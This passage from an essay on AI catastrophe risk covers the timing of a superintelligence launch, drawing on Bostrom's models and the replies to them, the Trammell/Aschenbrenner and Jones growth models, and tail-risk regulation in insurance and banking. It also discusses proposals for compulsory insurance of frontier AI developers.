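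*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the future of AI is under collective control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, and questions whether a democratic majority anywhere wants god-like systems. This is hard to reconcile with Cowen's view that people have already taken the plunge. The number of further exposures is partly a political decision, unlike the roulette player's sixth chamber or an earthquake. But that helps only if governments can enforce an agreement on developers who would gain by breaking it.

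### The argument as an expected-value calculation

An ordinary expected-value calculation has a place for every premise. Let p be the chance of ruin under a policy of building advanced AI, q the chance under a policy of refusing it, L the loss from ruin and B the net benefit of building it, apart from ruin. Building it has the higher expected value if:

B > (p − q) × L

The loss, L, is so large because ruin would be absorbing, meaning that it could not be undone. How the probability of ruin, p, grows over the life of the policy depends on whether the exposures repeat and whether each adds risk of its own. The danger of refusing the technology is q.

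Suppose AI would save 100 million lives by curing diseases. If only the eight billion people now alive count, this benefit outweighs any increase in the chance of extinction below 1.25 percentage points, so it would justify even the 1% risk that Bengio calls unacceptable. If losing all future generations makes extinction a hundred times worse, the limit falls to 1 in 8,000. Bengio's judgement is therefore easy to defend for someone who cares about the long future, but it doesn't follow from the deaths of people now alive alone.

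The formula leaves no separate role for ruin, but it is easy to misapply. One common mistake is to assess a single release instead of the policy it belongs to. Taleb made this point to Walker about smoking. The pleasure of a single cigarette may outweigh its tiny risk, but hardly anyone smokes just one, so "you've got to look at the activity, not an episode". Releasing an AI system may similarly make other releases more likely. If a release carries a 0.1% risk itself, but makes a rival 20 percentage points more likely to rush out a system with a 2% risk, it adds about 0.5% in total.

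Reversibility is also easy to undervalue. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw that would become apparent within months. If the developer runs the model only on its own computers and has a 90% chance of withdrawing it successfully, the chance of lasting harm is 1%. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy, withdrawal is impossible and the chance is 10%. In this case, keeping control of the model is worth considerable inconvenience. If Hunt and Yampolskiy are right, the chance of a successful withdrawal falls as models become more capable, so developers should look for such flaws while withdrawal still works.

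Small probability estimates also deserve distrust, especially when they come from people who want to go ahead. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers at the supplier of its booster rockets warned that the cold could make the seals fail. As Price recounts, a NASA manager answered, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real figure was about 1 in 100. The shuttle flew 135 missions in all, two of which killed their crews. The chance of losing two or more was about one in a million at the managers' figure and 39% at the engineers' figure.

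AI developers also have money and prestige at stake when they estimate the risks of their own systems. But the same distrust should apply to tiny estimates on the other side, including Hunt's one-in-a-trillion chance that anyone will build a superintelligence that people can control. If there is a 1% chance that his reasoning is mistaken, and a 50% chance of success if it is, the overall chance is at least 0.5%, five billion times his estimate.

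## State risk, transition risk and when to build advanced AI

Developers who don't build advanced AI now could still build it later. Waiting might give researchers time to make it safer, but it would also prolong any other dangers that AI could have reduced.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates with the time spent in a condition. Transition risk, which he called step risk, comes from passing from one condition to another, however long the passage takes. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of state risk. If nobody can deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029. Launching a superintelligent AI is a transition risk. If a launch this year would carry a 20% risk of ruin, delaying it until next year doesn't double that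 risk. The risk could rise or fall, depending on what people do with the extra year.

### The simplest timing rule

Suppose humanity faces a constant background hazard m each year, and a successful launch of superintelligence would end it. The launch itself has a probability P of causing ruin, which falls at a proportional rate r as safety research advances. If the launch happens after t years, the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is:

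e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

Waiting a little longer lowers the first factor at a proportional rate of m and raises the second at a rate of rP / (1 − P). Survival is most likely when the two rates are equal, which is when:

P = m / (m + r)

People should wait while the launch risk is above this level and launch once it has fallen that far. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a 2021 model by Binder with this way of trading background risk against launch risk. For an initial launch risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the rule gives these results:

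| Background hazard per year | Launch risk to accept | Wait | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 99 years | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% |

The top row uses Ord's estimate of natural risk, 1 in 10,000 per century. The bottom row is roughly the annual chance of death for someone who can expect to live another 40 years, which isn't a plausible hazard for humanity as a whole. The best time to launch therefore depends on whether the calculation counts the ruin of individuals or of humanity. Death is an absorbing state for each person, but humanity survives ordinary deaths because other people are born.

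The rule also assumes that only superintelligence can end the background hazard. If so, never launching means certain ruin, and even a very dangerous launch is better than none. But suppose a 1% annual hazard would disappear by itself after five years, as it might if the time of perils is short. Waiting it out would carry a 4.9% risk of ruin, after which people could delay the launch until it was almost perfectly safe. Under the rule, they would instead launch after eight years at a risk of 9%.

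### Surgery instead of roulette

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it he will probably die within months. Bostrom rejects the comparison to Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence, which might cure most of what kills them.

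The comparison suits individuals better than humanity, because all individuals will die without some great medical advance, while there is much less evidence that humanity has a fatal condition. Bostrom's calculations are about individuals. He takes a "person-affecting" perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations to later work.

His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises average life expectancy when:

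(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit falls to 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good as life today, it rises to 67%.

Bostrom notes that x could also be the expected share of the population that dies. A launch certain to kill 97% of people would then score the same as one with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would think it monstrous to kill 97% of the population so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet the survivors could at least have descendants, which is impossible after extinction. The model leaves out that difference because it counts extinction only as eight billion deaths.

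### How long to wait

Bostrom next lets safety research reduce the launch risk over time. These are some of the delays that maximise the life expectancy of people now alive:

| Annual fall in launch risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
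| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Launching early makes sense if progress on safety is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. But an early launch can still be dangerous. With an initial risk of 80% and safety progress of 1% a year, the launch comes after 14 years under Bostrom's formula, when the chance of catastrophe is still 69%.

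Discounting the future makes people in this model more willing to delay a launch, because it reduces the value of centuries of extra life more than that of the next few decades. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk worth taking, if the alternative is never to launch, therefore falls from 97% to 44%. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the best delay rises from zero to 29 years, but it returns to zero if life after a successful launch would be twice as good. If the improvement in life is large enough, discounting favours an earlier launch, since people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

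Bostrom also allows for people who value each extra year less as their lives get longer. He notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. His main version sets the strength of this effect at γ = 0.26, based on studies of how people value length of life. With 3% discounting, a doubling in quality of life, an initial risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, this lengthens the best delay only from 6.7 to 8.4 years. But someone with that γ would accept a nearly 40% chance of immediate death in return for a just over 60% chance of doubling their remaining life. Anyone who would refuse that gamble is more cautious than Bostrom's main version assumes.

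### A short pause before deployment

Safety research may go faster once there is a finished system to study. Bostrom therefore separates the years before developers can build superintelligence from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it. In his example, the launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, by 25% over the next year, at 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and at 2% a year from then on. The first 1.3 years of the pause cut the risk almost in half.

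If the system already exists and research proceeds at the slower of the two middle rates, the best pause is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each pause ends exactly when one of the faster periods of research ends. The recommended lengths therefore come largely from the assumed schedule, which has no direct evidence behind it because nobody has yet had a superintelligence to study.

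Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then deploy it carefully. Suppose superintelligence is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and research before then would reduce it by 5% a year. If people could choose the speed of development as well as the length of the pause, the best plan under his model would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years ahead of the original schedule. This assumes that hurrying wouldn't make the later safety work less effective. A rushed developer might have worse tools for studying its system, or rivals so close that any pause could lose it the lead.

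Safety tests would let developers use evidence to decide how long to pause. In another of Bostrom's models, developers don't know the risk and consider seven levels from 1% to 99% equally likely. Riskier systems fail tests more often, so developers launch sooner after passes and later after failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in both scenarios if developers act on the results.

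The case for haste also depends on superintelligence being the only way to live much longer. If other medical advances cut the annual risk of death before launch to 1 in 1,400, the best pause for an existing system with a 50% risk rises from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. Bostrom thinks such medical advances are more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away.

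### Replies to Bostrom

Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the paper's position accelerationist and "abhorrent". He was surprised that Bostrom had left out the people who might live in the future, since Bostrom's earlier work stressed their enormous number. He also doubts that people want what the model maximises. If an average person were asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000, Häggström expects that they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would more likely find the question absurd.

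Häggström's title is only partly fair, because Bostrom recommends a pause before deployment in many cases and says that his models don't by themselves support any policy. The objection about consent is stronger. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and Häggström thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Jan Kulveit similarly objected, in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that Bostrom's analysis leaves the timing of the surgery to a utilitarian planner. Ordinary people also want things that a count of healthy life-years leaves out, such as the survival of the world.

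Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. That is a good answer for one patient, but a single launch of superintelligence would affect billions of people, who have different reasons to want it early or late. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill have the most to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait for better odds. Averaging over all of them can't show who is entitled to decide.

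Another participant in the discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If any of them had lost, nobody alive today would have been born. Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view isn't his whole morality and that philosophers often study one part of a complicated view at a time. This answer defends his method, but it doesn't make the results a guide for anyone who cares about humanity's survival for its own sake.

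People may care less about whether humanity continues than Bostrom's critics suppose. One of his defenders pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way. Low birth rates are weak evidence, since a person can want few children and still want humanity to continue. The survey is better evidence that people don't automatically give extinction the special weight that longtermists do.

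### When faster growth reduces total risk

Economists have studied a broader version of the timing problem, in which technology creates some dangers and removes others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with pure state risk, where the annual hazard depends only on the level of technology. The total risk therefore depends on how long society spends at each level. If X is the sum of the hazards over all time, the chance of surviving forever is e^(−X).

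Suppose society must spend 100 years at a level of technology with a 0.5% annual hazard of ruin before reaching complete safety. Its chance of survival is 61%. If technology advances twice as fast, society passes through this period in 50 years and the chance rises to 78%. If progress stops at the dangerous level, ruin is eventually certain. Faster growth can therefore reduce the total risk even if it raises the hazard in the near future by bringing dangerous technology sooner.

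Growth can also make people willing to spend more on safety, as in the Aschenbrenner model that Thorstad criticised. The hazard may then rise at first and later fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve. People who expect fast growth have a more valuable future to protect, and so more reason to make sacrifices for safety now.

That mechanism depends on safety policy responding to technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which policy improves on a fixed timetable. The hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), X is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and ruin is certain under the same timetable.

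Carl Shulman, quoted in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, made a related objection to an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. That version treats policy on existential risk as a single decision by the whole world about how much consumption to give up for safety. Real countries and companies compete, and each may gain from a risk that falls mostly on others. Wealth might make all of them want more safety without helping them agree on it.

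Transition risk changes the result again. Suppose each advance in technology is dangerous in itself, and the annual hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total transition risk by 2^(ζ−1):

| ζ | Effect of doubling the speed on total transition risk |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls by 29% |
| 1 | none |
| 2 | doubles |

When ζ is 1, going faster only brings the same experiments forward. When ζ is above 1, running experiments close together is more dangerous than running them one at a time, perhaps because people have less time to learn from each. Even then, stopping is not the safest choice if there is any state risk, because the growth rate that minimises risk "remains positive", according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

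The safest rate may be positive but still slower than today's. Suppose that at today's speed state risk contributes 0.1 to X and transition risk contributes 0.4, with ζ equal to 2. Halving the speed doubles the state risk and halves the transition risk, so each contributes 0.2. X falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and the chance of survival rises from 61% to 67%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate "may easily be high", but that depends on how much of the total risk is transition risk.

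Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results are also about speeding up technology in general, which they describe in the 2024 version of the paper as a "sector-neutral acceleration". It doesn't follow that speeding up AI alone would reduce risk, or that delaying AI while safety research continued would increase it.

### Accepting risk for growth

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when a society should keep using an AI that brings fast growth but might cause extinction, and when it should stop. In an example that The Digital Speaker's *AI* summarises, AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe. People might use it for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of catastrophe in exchange for incomes about 50 times as high.

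A short calculation reproduces these figures. Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level, let extinction have a utility of zero, and let survival with consumption c have a utility of:

6 + ln c

The 6 means that a year of life today is worth six times a year's consumption. Each year of using AI adds 0.1 to the utility of survival, but the 1% risk brings an expected loss of 1% of its current level. Using AI remains worthwhile until utility reaches 10, when the expected loss is also 0.1. Starting from 6, this takes 40 years. At an annual risk of 2%, the expected loss in the first year would be 0.12, which exceeds the gain of 0.1, so people should never start.

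The result is very sensitive to how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Keeping the same starting point but changing γ gives:

| γ | Years of using AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithm) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2.4% |

At γ = 2, the utility of survival can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so even unlimited wealth would be worth at most a one-in-seven risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of AI-driven growth. When γ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little risk of extinction, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is at or below 1, the planner tolerates far more risk, and the amount depends heavily on the growth rate.

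In Jones's work, the tolerable risk also rises a great deal if AI reduces ordinary mortality. Suppose a person discounts the future at 1% a year and has a 1% annual risk of death, which AI would halve. His discounted life expectancy would rise from 50 to about 67 years, enough to justify a one-off risk of immediate death of up to 25%. Extra income matters less to him as he gets richer, but an extra year of life is much closer in value to the years he would lose by dying. Longer lives therefore justify larger risks than higher incomes do, both here and in Bostrom's models.

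The basic example in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) doesn't let people stop AI, make it safer and then resume. Houlden's extension of the paper adds that option. Houlden later found an error in the code, which had been selecting the best choice among nearby ones instead of the best overall. The corrected results include pauses in some cases where the original results had none.

### The inputs that decide the timing

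Waiting to build advanced AI adds little risk if the background hazard is low, but the hazards of waiting include more than asteroids and volcanoes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year's delay could reduce total risk, because AI is probably the most dangerous transition ahead. It argues against a delay of hundreds or thousands of years, because other technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, might arrive in the meantime. The combined transition risk from those technologies is probably much larger than the total state risk. A delay that also held them back could safely last longer, though it would require more cooperation.

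The speed of safety research matters as much as the background hazard. With an initial launch risk of 20%, the simple rule gives these waits:

| Annual rate at which launch risk falls | Background hazard 0.1% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79 years | none | none |
| 10% | 30 years | 8 years | none |
| 50% | 9 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Nobody knows which row is right, because researchers can count the tests a system passes but can't measure how much each improvement lowers the probability of ruin.

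A pause might produce no safety research, and Bostrom lists ways in which it could backfire. Work might move to secret projects, military programmes or less careful countries, and computer hardware might keep improving, so that AI advances more suddenly when the pause ends. A leading developer could avoid some of these problems by using its lead to take extra precautions, but Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months long.

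The amount of progress needed to justify a pause depends on whether the aim is to protect humanity's survival or to benefit people now alive. If the background hazard to humanity is 0.1% a year, a five-year pause improves the chance of survival if it reduces a 20% launch risk to below 19.6%. In Bostrom's undiscounted model of people now alive, the same pause has to cut the risk to below about 10%.

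Many people care about both groups. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, individuals have a 2.5% annual risk of death, and humanity has a 0.1% annual risk of extinction. The best wait then depends on how valuable humanity's future is compared with 1,400-year lives for everyone now alive:

| Value of humanity's future | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Not counted | about 8 months |
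| Equal to the long lives of everyone now alive | about 7 years |
| Ten times as great | about 20 years |
| The only thing counted | about 30 years |

People who agree about the risks and the rate of progress can therefore still disagree about whether to launch within months or wait for decades, mostly because they value future people differently.

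## Ruin and tail-risk rules in insurance and banking

Regulators of insurers and banks also have to decide how much risk of ruin to accept, and they state the answer as a number. They don't have to settle the value of future generations, because they decide about one firm at a time.

The main capital rule of Solvency II, the European Union's insurance law, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss. *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, published by the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, states that this capital must match the insurer's value at risk over one year at a confidence level of 99.5%. The calculation covers every quantifiable risk, including risks from policies the insurer expects to sell in the next 12 months. If its model is right, an insurer with exactly this much capital has a 0.5% chance of losing it all within the year.

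Lundberg's bound covers an unlimited future, but Solvency II limits the risk of failure over only one year, and that risk accumulates. An insurer that always stayed exactly at the limit of 0.5% a year would have a 22% chance of failing within 50 years (1 − 0.995^50) and a 63% chance within 200.

Regulators can accept some risk of failure at each firm because other firms survive. Another insurer can take over the policies of one that fails, and another bank can take over a failed bank's deposits, usually with a public guarantee for small savers. A stricter limit on the risk of failure would also require firms to hold more capital, which customers would pay for in higher premiums.

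This reasoning assumes that firms mostly fail separately. Suppose a country has 100 insurers, each with a 0.5% annual chance of failure. If the failures are independent, one insurer fails about every two years and the other 99 can absorb its customers. If instead the only event that could ruin any of them would ruin all 100, each insurer still meets the same standard, but the country has a 0.5% chance each year of losing its whole insurance industry.

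### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The Bank for International Settlements, which publishes the international Basel standards for banks, defines value at risk as the worst expected loss over a given period at a given confidence level. If a portfolio's one-day value at risk is $10 million at 99%, its losses should exceed $10 million on at most one day in a hundred. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses that exceed value at risk.

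These two portfolios have the same value at risk:

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with 97% probability | none | none |
| Loss with 2% probability | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss with 1% probability | $20 million | $200 million |
| Value at risk, at either 97.5% or 99% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall at 97.5% | $14 million | $86 million |

Portfolio B's worst 2.5% of cases consist of the whole 1% chance of losing $200 million and 1.5 percentage points of the 2% chance of losing $10 million. The average loss in these cases is (1 × 200 + 1.5 × 10) / 2.5, or $86 million.

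Earlier Basel rules for trading losses used value at risk at 99%. The current rules use expected shortfall at 97.5%, which the Bank for International Settlements requires banks to calculate daily for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses its own model. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, with value at risk at 2.33 standard deviations and expected shortfall at 2.34. With a fat-tailed Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, expected shortfall is 11% higher than value at risk.

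Solvency II still uses value at risk, so the capital it requires does not depend on how far losses could exceed the cut-off. Expected shortfall does depend on this, but people usually know least about the size of the very worst losses. If portfolio B's largest loss were $2 billion instead of $200 million, its expected shortfall would be $806 million, and a bank might have no data to determine which estimate of the largest loss was right.

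Regulators therefore don't rely on these measures alone. Banks must hold a buffer of capital above the minimum, and a bank that dips into it can keep operating but has to limit dividends and bonuses. In a stress test, supervisors describe a severe recession and work out how much capital each bank would have left, without having to say how likely the recession is.

### How the tools failed in 1998 and 2008

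Long-Term Capital Management was an American hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton, the economist who had joined Samuelson in criticising growth betting. At the start of 1998 its assets were worth more than 25 times its own capital, so a 4% fall in their value was enough to wipe it out. According to its models, which relied heavily on recent market data, its wide variety of positions was well diversified. In August Russia defaulted on some of its debt. Investors rushed into the safest assets, and most of the fund's positions lost money together while other firms with similar positions were also selling. The fund lost more than $4 billion within months. In September the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together a group of banks, which put in about $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

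Even a moderate correlation between losses can make a large total loss far more likely. Suppose a fund holds ten positions whose monthly gains and losses are normally distributed, average zero and have a standard deviation of $10 million each. The chance of losing more than $100 million in a month is about 1 in 1,300 if the positions are independent, but about 1 in 20 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

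In 2008 similar mistakes affected the whole financial system. Lenders and rating agencies had estimated mortgage defaults using data from decades in which American house prices had never fallen steeply across the whole country. Banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities that were very safe as long as defaults were mostly independent. When house prices fell nearly everywhere, defaults rose together. The insurer AIG had promised to cover losses on many of these securities without holding enough reserves, and needed an $85 billion emergency loan from the Federal Reserve.

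Banks had also learned to exploit the rules. Many could calculate their required capital with their own models, so they gained from models that showed little risk. Suppose a bank buys $100 million of a bond with a 0.9% chance of default. Its value at risk at 99% is zero because the chance of default is below 1%, but the bank still collects extra interest for bearing the risk. If a default would make the bond worthless, expected shortfall at 97.5% is $36 million. AnalystPrep's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB)*, a study guide to the later reform, lists as a weakness of value at risk that it fails to encourage banks to monitor tail risk.

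Regulators responded by raising capital requirements, adding the buffers and making stress tests routine. Banks must now base expected shortfall on a period of severe market stress, not just on recent data. The Basel standards also limit how much capital a bank can save by using its own models. The Bank for International Settlements requires supervisors to approve models desk by desk. Each desk must also keep passing tests of how well its model explains its profits and losses. A desk left out of the bank's application must wait at least a year to use a model, which makes it harder for banks to switch methods when it suits them.

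*Por qué es necesaria una regulación como Solvencia II* (Pujol, 2020) recounts how the European Commission appointed experts in late 2008 to review financial supervision. Solvency II took effect in 2016. According to the European Commission, amendments that apply from 30 January 2027 add tools for managing risks to the financial system as a whole. These reforms do more to address losses that occur together and gaming of the rules than to address the shortage of historical data. Models can now use data from the 2008 crisis, but they have no data on kinds of crisis that have never happened.

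### Passing on the worst losses

A firm can also pay someone else to bear losses it could not survive. An insurer might keep the first $100 million of losses from a hurricane and pay a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, to cover the next $400 million. The reinsurer can afford this because it also covers earthquakes in Japan and floods in Germany, and all these disasters are unlikely to happen in the same year.

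Catastrophe bonds pass the risk to investors, who put money into a trust and earn a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this protects the insurer from investors who can't pay, but makes the cover expensive. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of insurance against cyberattacks.

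Some risks are too large or too unfamiliar for private firms to insure. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism. Airlines and builders could no longer meet the insurance conditions of their loans, so aircraft were grounded and major construction projects stopped. The US government then agreed to share future losses, and insurers resumed coverage. Trout and colleagues describe this programme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the cost.

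The American scheme for nuclear accidents makes the industry cover more of its own losses. *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 encouraged private investment by capping each plant's liability. Plant owners buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors share the excess. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts their contribution at up to $158 million for each of 95 reactors, which brings total coverage, including the private insurance, to $15.5 billion. The NRC gives a total of more than $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

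The scheme has worked in one serious accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979. According to the NRC, insurance money was available by the time the governor of Pennsylvania recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. The shared bill also gives each owner a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. The blogger Reddy credits it with helping to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry regulates itself.

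### Insurers and AI losses

Insurers are now deciding how much of the risk from AI to accept. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses because they didn't mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) illustrates why this worries insurers with the example of a badly adjusted AI vision system that passes a whole run of defective products, so that one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Trout and colleagues add that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders at once.

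In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use the exclusions, though nobody will know how many use them until policies come up for renewal. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

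A few insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, covering losses from false outputs, leaked data and similar failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much, and that insurers could provide cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards.

Insurers have helped make other technologies safer. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment that was causing fires. More recently, researchers used malpractice claims from several insurers to find out why patients died under anaesthesia, and the resulting safety measures helped reduce deaths sharply. In both cases, though, the accidents were frequent enough to study and small enough for society to recover from.

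### Proposals for compulsory cover

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration favours legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But liability gives a company little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay. Compulsory insurance is one answer, because the insurer has money at stake and can charge careless customers more. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares this to car insurance, which nearly every American state requires and which gave insurers a reason to fund crash-safety ratings.

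In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes requiring each of the few developers of the most advanced models to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not buy this cover from an insurer they own, since it would do little to restrain its parent company.

The market would not supply this cover by itself. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He thinks the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. He therefore proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or that the government require insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026)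 add in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that a mutual would enforce safety standards and have members review one another's incidents. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain from a larger market for AI insurance.

Other proposals copy more of the nuclear scheme. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) combines compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of their licences.

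In his own review of past catastrophes, Trout finds that insurers price risks fairly well when they know about them, even if the probabilities are uncertain, as with nuclear accidents. They did badly with terrorism and with business closures in the pandemic, which they had hardly considered. He points out that governments and markets didn't foresee these either. Advanced AI could produce both kinds of surprise, and $2 billion is small compared with the worst of them. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion.

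The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for some of these larger risks before a catastrophe happens. As Trout and colleagues describe it, he would expand punitive damages, the extra sums courts award to punish and deter, to reflect the expected loss from near misses. Suppose one in a thousand incidents of a certain type would become a $10 trillion catastrophe that no company could pay for. If a developer had to pay $10 billion for each incident, it would bear roughly the full expected cost. An earlier paper by Trout, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), likewise recommends compulsory insurance for events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. The one-in-a-thousand figure is hard to estimate, and if the true figure were one in a million, the right charge would be $10 million.

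### Where insurance stops

An insurer can usually correct a bad estimate as claims come in, but claims involving AI would soon be out of date. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. If that continued for five years, the length would grow about 33,000-fold, and most of the claims an insurer had collected in that time would involve much weaker systems than the ones it was insuring. The insurer would also have no claims from which to estimate the risk of ruin itself.

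Reinsurance also depends on someone outside the disaster. Reinsurers can spread Florida's hurricane losses around the world, but humanity has no outside party to absorb the losses from its own ruin. Another firm can take over a failed insurer's policies, but nothing comparable is possible after human extinction. Solvency II tolerates a 0.5% chance of an insurer failing each year, and applying that tolerance to extinction would mean 40 million expected deaths a year.

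Human extinction would leave no one to receive a payout. If a catastrophe bond lost its value only when everyone died, investors would treat it as practically safe, because none of them would be alive to miss the money. Its price would therefore be almost useless for estimating the chance of extinction.

Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggest that covering related risks may help to control it. This works if the same precautions prevent both. Where they don't, an insurer has far too little financial incentive to prevent extinction. Suppose it has sold $2 billion of cover. A precaution that cuts the annual chance of a $2 billion accident from 1% to 0.5% saves it $10 million a year on average. One that cuts the annual chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.05% would save it at most $1 million a year, even if claims could still be paid, but would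 prevent four million expected deaths.

### What could carry over to AI

Some of the rules could still help without any payout. The most basic is to state how much risk is acceptable before taking it. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, developers of the most advanced models who sign its safety chapter have to define what risk they would accept and go ahead only if a model meets their criteria. Unlike Solvency II, which sets the same numerical tolerance for every insurer, the code lets each developer choose its own criteria, which can be based on what a model is able to do and need not include a probability.

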